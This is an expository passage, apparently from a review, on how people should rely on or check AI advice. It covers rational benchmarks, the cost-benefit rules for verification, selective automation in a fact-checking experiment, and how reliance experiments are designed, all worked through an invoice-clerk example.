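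For the lower bound, a clustering algorithm sorts the signals into k groups of similar cases, and the agent treats all the cases in a group as the same. An agent who knew the exact signal could ignore the detail and make the same choices, so grouping cannot raise the agent's expected payoff. But if the groups are very small, the agent again learns the answers to particular cases. Guo and colleagues guard against this with *cross-validation*. They use one part of the data to form the groups and choose the better adviser for each group, then test those choices on the rest. As k rises, the payoff on the first part goes up, but so does the gap between the payoffs on the two parts, so they pick a k that balances a high payoff against a small gap.

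The lower bound's accuracy depends on what the groups capture. If the groups match the flags, the estimate for the invoices is 840. If the algorithm groups invoices by amount, and the amount is unrelated to who is right, the estimate stays at the baseline of 800. The clerk who reads the flags would then seem to beat the best possible decision-maker by 40 invoices.

The choice of bound matters because Guo and colleagues used the upper one for the main results of their reanalysis of three published experiments. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with grouped signals, which is a fair check on which loss is larger but does not show how large either loss is. The estimate of Rm has the same weakness as the estimate of R, since the agent needs the odds for each case to rank the cases.

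*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer method, which replaces the groups with a prediction model that learns from the data how likely each state is given the signal. The agent takes the model's probabilities as its beliefs and picks the best action. This method also needs cross-validation, and the probabilities have to be accurate, so that events rated at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The paper compares three types of model, from linear regression to neural networks, to see how much the result depends on the choice.

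All of these figures would also have been somewhat different with another sample of cases. Guo and colleagues estimate this variation with a *bootstrap*, in which they draw many random samples from their data, recalculate every figure for each sample, and look at the spread. For 1,000 invoices sorted by flag, Δ is 40 invoices, but its 95% range would be wide, from roughly 15 to 65. Both losses would be just as uncertain because they are divided by Δ. A bootstrap does not correct for hindsight, because if every case in the data is unique, the agent knows the answers in every sample drawn from them.

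### What the choice between two recommendations leaves out

R is a ceiling on expected performance only for people who must adopt one of the two recommendations and who know nothing relevant beyond the recorded signal. Guo and colleagues describe it as a ceiling for anyone in the experiment, but a clerk who also remembers a phone call with the supplier could do better.

A person could also beat the benchmark by giving an answer that neither they nor the AI first proposed. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a person working with an AI may average two numerical predictions, or settle on a category that neither had picked at first. Suppose a person and an AI each estimate the value of a house, with independent, unbiased errors that have a standard deviation of $10,000. An agent who must choose one of the two estimates, with no other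 information, can do no better than that $10,000. Averaging the estimates reduces the standard deviation to about $7,100, so a person who did this would score above the benchmark. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not suit continuous answers and leave the extension to later work.

Restricting the agent to choosing between the clerk's decision and the AI's can matter even when there are only two possible actions. Under a low flag, the clerk and the AI agree on 230 invoices and are both wrong on 35 of them, or 15%. Suppose the rate is the same for the invoices that both want to pay, and that paying a bad invoice costs ten times as much as holding a good one. Paying then has an expected cost of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, compared with 0.85 for holding, so the best decision is to hold these invoices, but the restricted agent has to pay them. The 2025 method lets the agent take any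 available action.

Every version of the benchmark scores decisions against a right answer, so none applies to the career and relationship questions that outcome grading also couldn't handle. The benchmarks also ignore the effort of gathering information. Wu and colleagues analysed one type of chart that is an animation of one possible outcome after another, and they note in a footnote that a rational agent would watch it forever. People often stop watching quite soon, which may be why they got the least information from it. The benchmark counts the information they missed as a loss, even if it wasn't worth the extra time.

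Holstein and colleagues show that a rational person who counts effort will sometimes accept advice from an AI that is less accurate than they are. Under a low flag, the clerk's own judgment is right 75% of the time and the AI's 65%. If a right decision is worth $50 more than a wrong one, working out an answer independently is worth $5 more per invoice than accepting the AI's recommendation. A clerk for whom that work costs more than $5 should accept the recommendation, even though the benchmark assigns a reliance loss of 40 invoices per 1,000 to anyone who always accepts it. Guo and colleagues' experimental design doesn't show the effect of this cost, because participants have already answered alone when the advice appears. In an accounts office, the clerk could save that work by accepting the recommendation straight away.

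## When checking an AI's answer is worth its cost

Some researchers account for effort in the benchmark by subtracting a penalty for it, c, from the payoff before working out the best choice. By that standard, a person who accepts some wrong answers may be choosing optimally.

### Accepting the answer or doing the work

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, give the person two options. They can accept the AI's recommendation at no cost, or ignore it and solve the task alone, which costs c whether or not the solution turns out to be right. Holstein and colleagues use the same model with a more general payoff rule. Write r for the reward for a right decision and s for the penalty for a wrong one, so that V = r + s. The expected payoffs are

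accept: pA × V − s

solve: pH × V − s − c

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

pA ≥ pH − c/V

The AI can be less accurate than the person by up to c/V, and its answers can still be worth accepting. Bansal and colleagues illustrate the model with a person who never makes mistakes. Solving the problem costs this person 0.5, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so V is 2 and the threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 75%. This person should therefore accept an AI answer that has up to a 25% chance of being wrong.

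Suppose V is 20 euros for the accounts clerk, and judging an invoice from scratch takes 3 euros' worth of time. The margin is 15 percentage points, so the AI has to be right only 60% of the time for the clerk to be better off accepting its answer. The AI exceeds that threshold even under a low flag, where the clerk is more accurate than the AI, so the clerk should accept every recommendation.

Holstein and colleagues call such acceptance over-reliance. They attribute it to a "misalignment of incentives", which they tried to correct with a bonus for solving tasks independently. Whether anything needs correcting depends on the goal, which the inequality doesn't specify. If only accuracy matters, the clerk relies on the AI too much. If the clerk's time also matters, accepting the recommendation is the best choice, and a bonus that changed it would waste money.

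Bansal and colleagues also assume that the person is equally accurate on every case and that the AI's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right. Holstein and colleagues keep the assumption about the AI's confidence but let the person's accuracy vary from case to case.

### Checking without redoing the task

The accept-or-solve model leaves out a third option: looking for mistakes in the AI's answer without redoing the work. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that reports whether a maze has a way through. If it only answers "yes", a person can confirm this only by solving the maze. If it also draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. This check can confirm a "yes" but can't disprove it, because a maze with one bad route may still have a good one.

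Automatic checks can also take less work than solving the problem. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) tests a check in which a language model works backwards from a proposed answer to see whether it can recover the same answer. This check generated about a fifth as much text as solving the problem again.

For other tasks, checking an AI's answer takes almost as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, point out that reading an AI's explanation of a reading-comprehension answer takes about as much effort as reading the passage. They treat doing the task, verifying the AI's answer and relying on it as strategies that require different amounts of effort and bring different benefits. In their view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only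 if it makes verifying easy enough compared with the alternatives.

The rule for checking follows from comparing two expected losses. Let d be the chance that a check finds an error when there is one. Assume for now that the person corrects every error they find and never rejects a right answer. Accepting without checking loses (1 − pA) × V on average. Checking costs c and still lets some errors through, for an average loss of c + (1 − pA) × (1 − d) × V. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

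(1 − pA) × d × V > c

or, equivalently, when pA is below 1 − c/(d × V).

Suppose the clerk can check a recommendation by looking up the purchase order and the delivery note. A check costs 3 euros and finds 80% of the AI's errors, and each error found saves 20 euros. Checking is therefore worth its cost when the AI's chance of being right is below 1 − 3/(0.8 × 20) = 81.25%. Under a high flag, where the AI is right 90% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.60 euros, less than its cost. Under a low flag, where the AI is right 65% of the time, it saves an average of 0.35 × 0.8 × 20 = 5.60 euros. The clerk should check recommendations with low flags and accept the rest.

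| Policy | Wrong decisions | Mistakes, per invoice | Checking, per invoice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 20% | €4.00 | €0.00 | €4.00 |
| Check everything | 4% | €0.80 | €3.00 | €3.80 |
| Check low flags only | 8.8% | €1.76 | €1.20 | €2.96 |
| Check high flags only | 15.2% | €3.04 | €1.80 | €4.84 |

The cheapest policy leaves more than twice as many wrong decisions as checking everything. Out of 1,000 invoices, 88 go wrong: 60 that the clerk didn't check and 28 that the clerk checked but missed the error. Checking the high flags as well would catch another 48 errors and save 960 euros, but the extra checks would cost 1,800 euros. Under outcome grading, all 88 would still count as over-reliance.

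Without the flags, the clerk would know only that the AI is right 80% of the time. That is just below the threshold, so the clerk would have to check everything, at 3.80 euros an invoice. The flags save 84 cents an invoice by showing where the errors are likely to be.

The right choice also depends on how much checking costs the person doing it. *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (2026) models a platform that recommends a product to consumers whose costs of investigating it differ. Those with low costs investigate, and those with high costs accept the recommendation without investigating if accepting is better than rejecting. Similarly, a clerk who needs 3 euros' worth of time to check a low-flag invoice should check it, while a slower colleague who needs 6 euros' worth should accept it unchecked.

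### What moves the threshold

The table below changes one feature of the invoice example at a time. The last two rows assume that the clerk reverses every recommendation that fails the check.

| Change | Check if the AI's accuracy is below | Invoices worth checking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.25% | Low flags |
| V falls to €10 | 62.5% | None |
| V rises to €50 | 92.5% | All |
| The check costs €1 | 93.75% | All |
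| The check finds 50% of errors | 70% | Low flags |
| The check finds every error | 85% | Low flags |
| The check also rejects 10% of right answers | 72.2% | Low flags |
| The check also rejects 20% of right answers | 65% | None (low flags break even) |

**Stakes.** The clerk should check nothing if V is below 10.71 euros, only the low flags if V is between 10.71 and 37.50 euros, and every invoice if V is higher. Penalties can raise the stakes for the person checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers check AI-written briefs because courts punish them for invented citations, which makes skipping the check worse for them than doing it.

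People can also choose how thoroughly to check. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model companies that resell AI answers and can verify them first. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last and removes fewer errors, so it is best to stop when the next unit would cost as much as it saves. In their numerical example, 20% of answers start out wrong. A low-stakes user loses 2.5 by getting a wrong answer instead of a right one, and a high-stakes user loses 13. If these users did their own checking at the companies' costs, the low-stakes user should stop when about 11% of answers were still wrong, and the high-stakes user at about 5%. The high-stakes user has about five times as much to lose and should put in a little over twice the effort. Once high-stakes users make up about a quarter of customers, the companies do better to buy answers from a more expensive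 model that makes fewer mistakes.

*VEX-Bench* (2026) compared the cost of generating an article with the cost of having an AI system fact-check it. For articles by Sonnet 4.5, checking cost about 13 times as much as generating, roughly 18 US cents against 1.4. For two cheaper models, it cost more than 100 times as much. These ratios don't show whether checking is worthwhile, because the rule compares the cost of a check with the loss from an error. If the clerk's check cost 20 euro cents, it would be worthwhile whenever the AI was less than 98.75% accurate.

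Human checkers cost far more. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of a check as proportional to the expert's wage and to how long the truth takes to emerge, and inversely proportional to the expert's experience. More experienced experts check faster but charge more, so hiring one can make a check more expensive.

A check that finds fewer than 43% of errors isn't worth 3 euros even on low flags. Even a perfect check would raise the threshold only to 85%, which is still too low to justify checking the high flags.

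**False alarms and base rates.** Let f be the chance that a check rejects a right answer. If the person reverses every answer that fails, each false alarm turns a right decision into a wrong one, and the rule becomes

[(1 − pA) × d − pA × f] × V > c

False alarms do the most harm when errors are rare, because there are more correct answers to reject. Suppose f is 10% and the clerk checks 100 high-flag invoices. The check catches 8 of the 10 errors but also rejects 9 of the 90 correct answers, so acting on every alarm would do harm even if the check were free. Since most of the alarms are false, a rational agent would ignore them, which makes the check worthless. This agrees with Good's result that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected payoff.

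*HALLMARK* (2026), a study of language models that check citations, similarly finds that such checks are worthwhile only where bad citations are common or where a person reviews the ones the model flags. With f at 20%, the clerk only breaks even by checking a low-flag invoice, but a second look can make the check worthwhile. If the clerk could settle each alarm for another 5 euros, the second looks would cost an average of 2.05 euros per check, less than the 2.60 euros lost to false alarms without them.

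### Older versions of the calculation

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes an expected-value test for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. The test uses each one's miss and false-alarm rates, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure.

Suppose an operator misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of normal periods, while a machine misses 5% of failures but raises a false alarm in 10% of normal periods. If a miss carries a loss of 100 and a false alarm a loss of 10, the machine is the better choice only when failures occur in more than about 5% of periods. This comparison, like the rational baseline, assigns the whole job to one or the other, whereas the checking rule can treat each case differently.

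Another early analysis, *Systems with Human Monitors*, considers a machine that alerts a person, who then investigates. Designers usually set the alarm to optimize the machine's own detection and false-alarm rates, but that setting is not the best for the machine and the person together.

Bansal and colleagues make the same point about AI advice. The AI's accuracy matters only on cases where the person accepts its answer, so giving up some accuracy on other cases can be worthwhile. They trained models to maximise the team's expected payoff rather than the model's accuracy. One model, which predicted hospital deaths, became 0.4 percentage points less accurate while the team's expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But that measure also increases with confidence in the right answer. When they counted only right and wrong decisions, the team's payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765, so the evidence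 for the method is weaker than the argument for it.

### Long answers

A person can check an invoice once and be done, but a generated report may contain dozens of separate claims. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out what a reader learns by checking b of a document's n claims at random and finding them all true. If an unreliable document contains m false claims, its chance of passing is

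q = C(n − m, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims out of n. If the prior probability that the document is reliable is p, Bayes' rule raises it after a pass to p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

Suppose p is 50% and m is 2. If the reader checks five claims out of ten, an unreliable document passes 22% of the time, and a pass raises the probability that the document is reliable to 82%. If the reader checks five claims out of 80, an unreliable document passes 88% of the time, and a pass raises that probability only to 53%. For a pass to raise it to at least 80%, the reader has to check five claims in the ten-claim document but 40 in the 80-claim one.

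Whether 80% is enough depends on the payoffs. If accepting a reliable document gains G and accepting an unreliable one loses L, the reader should accept a document only when the probability that it is reliable is at least L/(G + L). This threshold is 80% if, for example, G is 20 euros and L is 80 euros.

Suppose each claim costs 50 cents to check. In the short document, checking nine claims costs 4.50 euros and is certain to expose at least one of the two false ones. Half the time, this gives the reader a document worth 20 euros, for an average value of 10 euros. The long document requires 40 checks before the reader can accept it, which cost 20 euros. Even perfect knowledge of its reliability would be worth only 10 euros, so the reader should discard it without checking anything.

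Bańka and Chudziak tested their formula on documents built from claims that other researchers had labelled true or false, and the results matched it closely. But they assumed that every individual check was correct, so the tests confirm the arithmetic without showing how well human readers would do. The effect of length is also much weaker if longer documents contain more errors. When a fifth of the claims in an unreliable document were false, the probability after a pass fell only from 82% to 76% as the length rose from 10 claims to 80.

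Multi-step tasks raise a similar problem. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, calculates that if each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 100-step task has only a 37% chance of having no errors. To keep that chance at 80% or more for each unchecked stretch, a person would have to check every 22 steps. If each step were right 99.9% of the time, they could check every 223 steps. A more reliable AI therefore needs far fewer checks, but a task twice as long still needs twice as many.

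*NOVA* (2026) allows for checking effort that grows even faster than length. Liang expects the link between length and effort not to hold where a computer can do the checking, as with software tests and formal proofs. The 80% target is also fixed, whereas under the checking rule the best interval would depend on V and c as well.

### Deciding without knowing the odds

The obvious objection to the checking rule is that people don't know pA or c until they have done some checking. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that users know roughly how well an AI performs on average but not how reliable it is on the task in front of them. Averages can also overstate the reliability users experience. Gans compares an AI to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make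 up 80% of the distance, so the average span beneath someone crossing is 6.8 metres. Users likewise encounter an AI's larger knowledge gaps more often than they would expect from a test that counts every gap once.

However, the clerk can apply the formula without knowing pA or d. The product (1 − pA) × d is the share of checks that find an error, which the clerk can count. Checking is worthwhile as long as that share is above c/V, which is 15% in the example. The true share is 28% for low flags and 8% for high ones.

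Fifty trial checks under each flag would find about 4 errors for the high flag and 14 for the other. Checking breaks even at 7.5 errors in 50, or 15%. The 50 checks on high flags would lose about 70 euros, while checking all 600 high-flag invoices in every 1,000 would lose 840 euros. The clerk doesn't need a precise estimate, because a wrong decision near the break-even rate loses little money. If 14% of checks found an error, a clerk who kept checking would lose only 20 cents per check.

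The clerk can learn c by timing a few checks, or guess it from how difficult a case looks. *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of readers who accept, verify or discard what they read, estimates the effort of a check from surface features of the text, such as how much the sentence lengths vary. The simulated readers also revise their beliefs about each kind of source. They count a checked item fully as evidence but give less weight to one they accepted unchecked, because they would notice only its obvious failures.

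A clerk who stops checking high flags learns little about whether they are still reliable. Learning theorists call this kind of problem *apple tasting*, because a taster can find out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) traces the study of these problems to work by Helmbold and colleagues in 2000.

The usual remedy is to check some accepted answers at random. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, use a cheap automatic check to accept some answers and reject others, and save an expensive check for the uncertain ones. They also send a small random share of the accepted and rejected answers to the expensive check, because otherwise the system could keep accepting wrong answers undetected. When the system adjusts its thresholds, it gives more weight to results from answers that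 were less likely to be checked, so if it checks one in 20 accepted answers, each error it finds among them counts as 20.

Spot-checking 5% of high-flag invoices would cost about 4 cents per invoice, after allowing for the errors found. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) teaches students a rougher version of the same policy. They check every reference an AI writes from memory, but only a 25% sample of the details a tool extracts from indexed papers.

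Gans shows that people can learn quickly from checks in narrow, repetitive work but slowly when tasks vary widely, because they then learn little about one task by checking another. The AI may also change. People who have stopped using it for a certain kind of task won't notice if a new version does that task well unless they deliberately try it again. Gans calls this an "abstention trap".

Spot checks are least helpful when errors are rare but disastrous. After 300 checks with no errors, the true error rate could still be about one in 100. If a mistake would cost 100,000 euros and a check costs 3, checking is worth the money even if it finds only one error in 33,000 cases. The clerk would need about 100,000 checks without an error to be reasonably sure that the rate was lower than that, so an ordinary run of error-free checks would not justify stopping.

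## Measuring against the best division of work with people as they are

A manager with invoices to process tomorrow has to work with the clerks already on the staff. Some researchers therefore ask how well an AI and real, fallible people could do with the best division of work between them, rather than how well an ideal reasoner could do.

The clerk who ignores the flags and follows the AI in a random 60% of disagreements gets 84% of high-flag invoices and 69% of low-flag ones right, or 780 in 1,000 overall. The AI alone gets 90% of the high-flag invoices right, and the clerk alone gets 75% of the low-flag ones right. The manager should therefore let the AI decide every high-flag invoice and give the clerk the rest without any advice. That yields 540 + 300 = 840 right decisions, as many as the rational benchmark, even though the clerk still ignores the flags.

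Letting the AI decide some cases and people decide the others is called *selective automation*. To set it up, the manager needs to know how accurate the clerk is with and without advice, but not why the clerk chooses at random. The manager could also round the advice off or show it on only some invoices, but nobody can test every version. Agarwal and colleagues have a method for finding the best version from one set of measurements.

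### From one curve to a division of work

The method is simplest for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives a probability x that the statement is true. These probabilities must be calibrated, so that 70% of the statements rated at 70% are true. V(x) is the probability that a person answers correctly after seeing x. It is unrelated to V, the payoff difference between a right and a wrong decision.

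An AI working alone answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when it is below, so it is right with probability max{x, 1 − x}. The designer compares that with V(x) and gives the case to whichever is higher. Three estimates from Agarwal and colleagues' own experiment show how this works:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see the figure are right, V(x) | Who should decide |
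|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | The AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | People |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | The AI |

The designer must also choose what to tell people about the cases they decide. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 57% for two-thirds of those cases and 81% for the other third. If people see the separate figures, they get 64% of the first group and 79% of the second right, or 69% overall. If they see only the average, 65%, they get V(0.65) = 67% right, so the designer should show the separate figures.

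Showing the exact figure is never worse than blurring it if V(x) is *convex*, meaning that the curve never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Blurring can help where the curve does rise above such a line, which could happen if people stopped working whenever the AI sounded sure. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes dividing AI predictions into a few broad levels for this kind of reason. *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2024) found in an experiment with loan underwriters that broader levels could improve decisions despite carrying less information.

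If V(x) is convex, the best achievable accuracy at each x is

W(x) = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}

The accuracy of the whole system is the average of W(x), weighted by how often the AI gives each x. This calculation does not include people's beliefs or effort. V(x) may be low because a person distrusts the AI or because they stop searching for evidence when the AI is confident, and the designer responds the same way in either case.

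The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on x, however the designer arrived at it. People who read "70%" must be equally accurate whether the AI rated every statement in the batch at 70% or rated half at 50% and half at 90%. This holds for a rational person whose evidence is independent of the AI's given the true answer. It can also hold for people who weigh evidence badly or adjust their effort, if they react only to x.

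The assumption fails if people know the same things as the AI. A person with exactly the AI's information can only guess when the AI is at 50%. But if the designer writes "50%" on a batch of statements that the AI is certain about, half of them true and half false, that person gets every one right.

A rational person could always copy the AI, so their V(x) would never fall below max{x, 1 − x}, and the designer would never gain by automating a decision. Automation improves accuracy only where people use the advice poorly.

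### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on 41,969 statements written from Wikipedia pages, of which 65.4% were true. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, without internet access. Participants could search the web and had an on-screen link for doing so. They used a slider to estimate the probability that each statement was true, and anything above 50% counted as answering "true". They then saw the right answer. Each correct answer earned 35 cents, and more accurate probabilities raised their chance of winning another $20.

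In the first round, in July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability that the statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but the two did well on different statements. When the AI's probability was 50%, its answer was no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had copied the AI. The curve of people's accuracy against the AI's probability was also approximately convex, so the best policy was to automate the statements below 33% or above 69% and show people the exact probability on the rest.

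The researchers then predicted how well five policies would work. They recorded the cut-offs in an amendment to their research plan dated 20 August (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, 2024). In September, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each policy, in random order. The times below count automated statements as taking zero time.

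| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | People's time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People | The AI's exact figure | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | One of three figures: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people | Only that 57% of their statements are true | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
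| The AI when confident, otherwise people | The AI's exact figure | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The predictions were right about the order of the main comparisons, and all were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. Together, the errors are larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.01). One is that people who saw every exact figure did worse in the second round than in the first. The largest was for people who had no help, probably because statements the AI is sure about are also slightly easier for people, which breaks the assumption that only x matters.

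The policy with three figures was the most demanding test, because nobody in the first round had seen such coarse advice. A common shortcut is to measure people's accuracy without help and assume it stays the same with it. This shortcut would have predicted 61% for the statements marked 24% and 74% for those marked 81%. V(x) predicted 73% and 79%, and people scored 73% and 78%.

### Why people did worse than the AI when it was confident

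Participants adjusted their estimates too little towards the AI's. To measure how much accuracy this lost, Agarwal and colleagues built a statistical model that combined each participant's stated probability with the AI's. The model was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the participants over both rounds. A rational person would have done at least as well as the model, so at least 7.7% of the participants' mistakes came from combining the evidence badly.

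Participants' main fault was overconfidence in their own judgment. In the first round, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that giving people's own evidence its proper weight would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting *automation neglect*, the habit of giving the AI's prediction too little weight, would have added only 0.1. These estimates are less secure than the policy results because they depend on a model of how people form beliefs, which the policy results do not, and because they were not in the research plan. An earlier experiment with radiologists pointed to automation neglect instead, though according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), its results also favoured giving most cases either to a person or to the AI.

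People also worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. In their original plan, the researchers asked whether the AI should withhold confident predictions to keep people working. Here it should not, because the lost effort made little difference to the quality of people's own evidence and the predictions were worth more than the effort they displaced.

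A designer might try to offset people's stubbornness by exaggerating the AI's figures, for example by showing 100% whenever the real figure is 75% or more. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people kept taking the figures at face value. Once people learned what the figures meant, accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for showing the real figures.

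### How little the advice added

When people had to decide every case, seeing the AI's figure raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its figure on the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. V(x) is nearly flat in the range left to people, so it hardly matters whether they know the AI's figure is 45% or 60%.

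The advice looks even less useful if people's time counts. Over 1,000 statements, the policy that shows the figure gets two more right answers than the policy that hides it, but takes about 67 more minutes, partly because it leaves more statements to people. Compared with letting the AI decide everything, the most accurate policy gets 16 more right answers per 1,000 statements and takes about five and a half hours of people's time, or 21 minutes per extra right answer. An employer who valued those 21 minutes at more than the payoff difference V would do better to automate everything.

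The finding concerns advice given as a single number. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, gave people search results and quotations without the AI's verdict. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when unaided people decided the 280 of 1,918 statements on which the AI was least confident, and to 91.3% when they had the evidence. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off from those that scored highest on the same statements, which probably makes selective automation look slightly better than it is. Even so, assistance added two points, a much larger gain than 0.2. A V(x) curve measured with bare probabilities can't predict this gain, because the quotations give people new information about the statement.

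### Selective automation as a yardstick elsewhere

Selective automation is a useful benchmark for any scheme that shows people AI advice, because it is often cheaper and a scheme that does no better is hard to justify. But selective automation works only if the AI's confidence identifies the cases where people would do better. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini on questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The AI was right on 68.9%, and the best way of routing questions by confidence reached 69.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was too similar on its right and wrong answers to identify those questions.

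Researchers often calculate the benchmark from answers they already have. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) did this for one task by keeping either the AI's answer or the participant's, depending on how far the AI's top choice was ahead of its second. This policy was the most accurate in the comparison, but the paper treats it only as a reference point because no separate group of people had worked under it.

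People may behave differently once they know that the AI has left a case to them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute breathing failure. For some possible diagnoses, mostly ones the AI had got wrong, half of the clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" instead of its prediction. These clinicians had confirmed beforehand that the message expressed no opinion about the patient. Yet they failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed for those conditions, compared with 31% when no AI was involved. A hospital that assumed clinicians would perform as well as they do unaided would have overestimated the system's safety. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people a probability under every policy, so their experiment doesn't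 show how well V(x) would predict responses to a message like this one.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, measure people's error rates with and without the AI's information, then show it only in the kinds of case where it reduces errors. Withholding it in other cases can help because free information can have negative value for real people, though not for a rational agent. The method requires data from both conditions, whereas V(x) requires only data from people who saw the advice. In two user studies, the resulting policy did as well as or better than letting people choose when to see the information. People may have followed advice less when they hadn't asked for it, which would have limited the gain.

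### What people could do and what they do now

A designer who must choose a policy this month should use V(x) rather than the rational benchmark. The rational benchmark might show that people are losing two points by misusing advice, but the designer can't recover those points by telling people to be rational. In the fact-checking experiment, automating the confident cases brought accuracy to within half a point of the statistical model's 75.3%.

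The rational benchmark becomes more useful when a person has to make every decision, perhaps because the law requires it. The best option under V(x) is then to show people the AI's figure, which left them about two points below the model. Only a change in how people use the figure could close that gap. V(x) is lower than the AI's own accuracy when the AI's advice is confident, which shows that people misuse that advice. But V(x) doesn't measure how much better they could do by combining the advice properly with their own evidence. It also doesn't explain their mistakes, so it can't be used to decide what to teach them.

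V(x) may also change. People might work harder if paid more than 35 cents, and training might make them less overconfident. Practice can change it too. As Jain and colleagues' participants became more skilled, even the search results and quotations stopped helping them, and more leading forms of advice began to do harm. A designer who has automated the confident cases would notice that people had improved on them only if a small random share still went to people, as with the clerk's spot checks on high flags.

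Agarwal and colleagues assume that V(x) stays the same when they estimate the effect of a better AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, is right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements when it can search the web. With this model, the best policy would leave 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people saw the AI's figure and decided on every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

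Even the small gain from keeping people involved may be an overestimate. GPT-4o could have low confidence in a statement only because it couldn't look it up, and a person with a search engine could do better. If a model has searched the web and still has low confidence, the evidence is probably conflicting or missing, which would make the statement hard for a person to judge too. Some of the statements may not have a clear answer. The researchers examined 20 of the newer model's apparent mistakes and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

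## Telling people the payoffs and the odds in reliance experiments

Agarwal and colleagues paid their fact-checkers for each right answer, showed them calibrated probabilities, and told them the correct answer after every statement. This gave all participants, including those who did badly, the means to do well. In many other experiments on AI advice, researchers leave out some of this information and still report that people relied on the AI too much or too little.

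Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if the experiment gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. An experiment passes their test if a rational agent with the same information as the participants could identify the action with the highest expected payoff. It can fail by leaving out the odds or the payoffs.

### Leaving out the odds

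Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people decide whether to book each of 20 flights. For each flight, they see its details, an AI's prediction of whether it will be late, and the AI's confidence in that prediction. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents each time they book a late flight or turn down one that is on time. The researchers tell participants that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are late.

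Participants need to know how often flights are late as well as how accurate the AI is. Suppose the AI correctly labels 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 500 flights in 1,000 are late, it predicts a delay for 400 late flights and 100 punctual ones, so 80% of its predicted delays are correct. If only 100 in 1,000 are late, it predicts a delay for 80 late flights and 180 punctual ones, so only 31% are correct. A participant who sees a predicted delay should decline the flight in the first case and book it in the second, but can't tell which case applies from the 80% figure alone.

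If the AI's confidence were the probability that its prediction about this flight is right, participants would no longer need to know how often flights are late. The instructions would have to say that the confidence is this probability, because "confidence in its prediction" could mean several things.

Suppose the researchers also show some participants an explanation of each prediction, and those participants follow wrong predictions more often. If the researchers assigned participants at random, they can conclude that the explanations caused the difference, but not that they caused over-reliance, because whether participants relied too much depends on odds the researchers never gave them.

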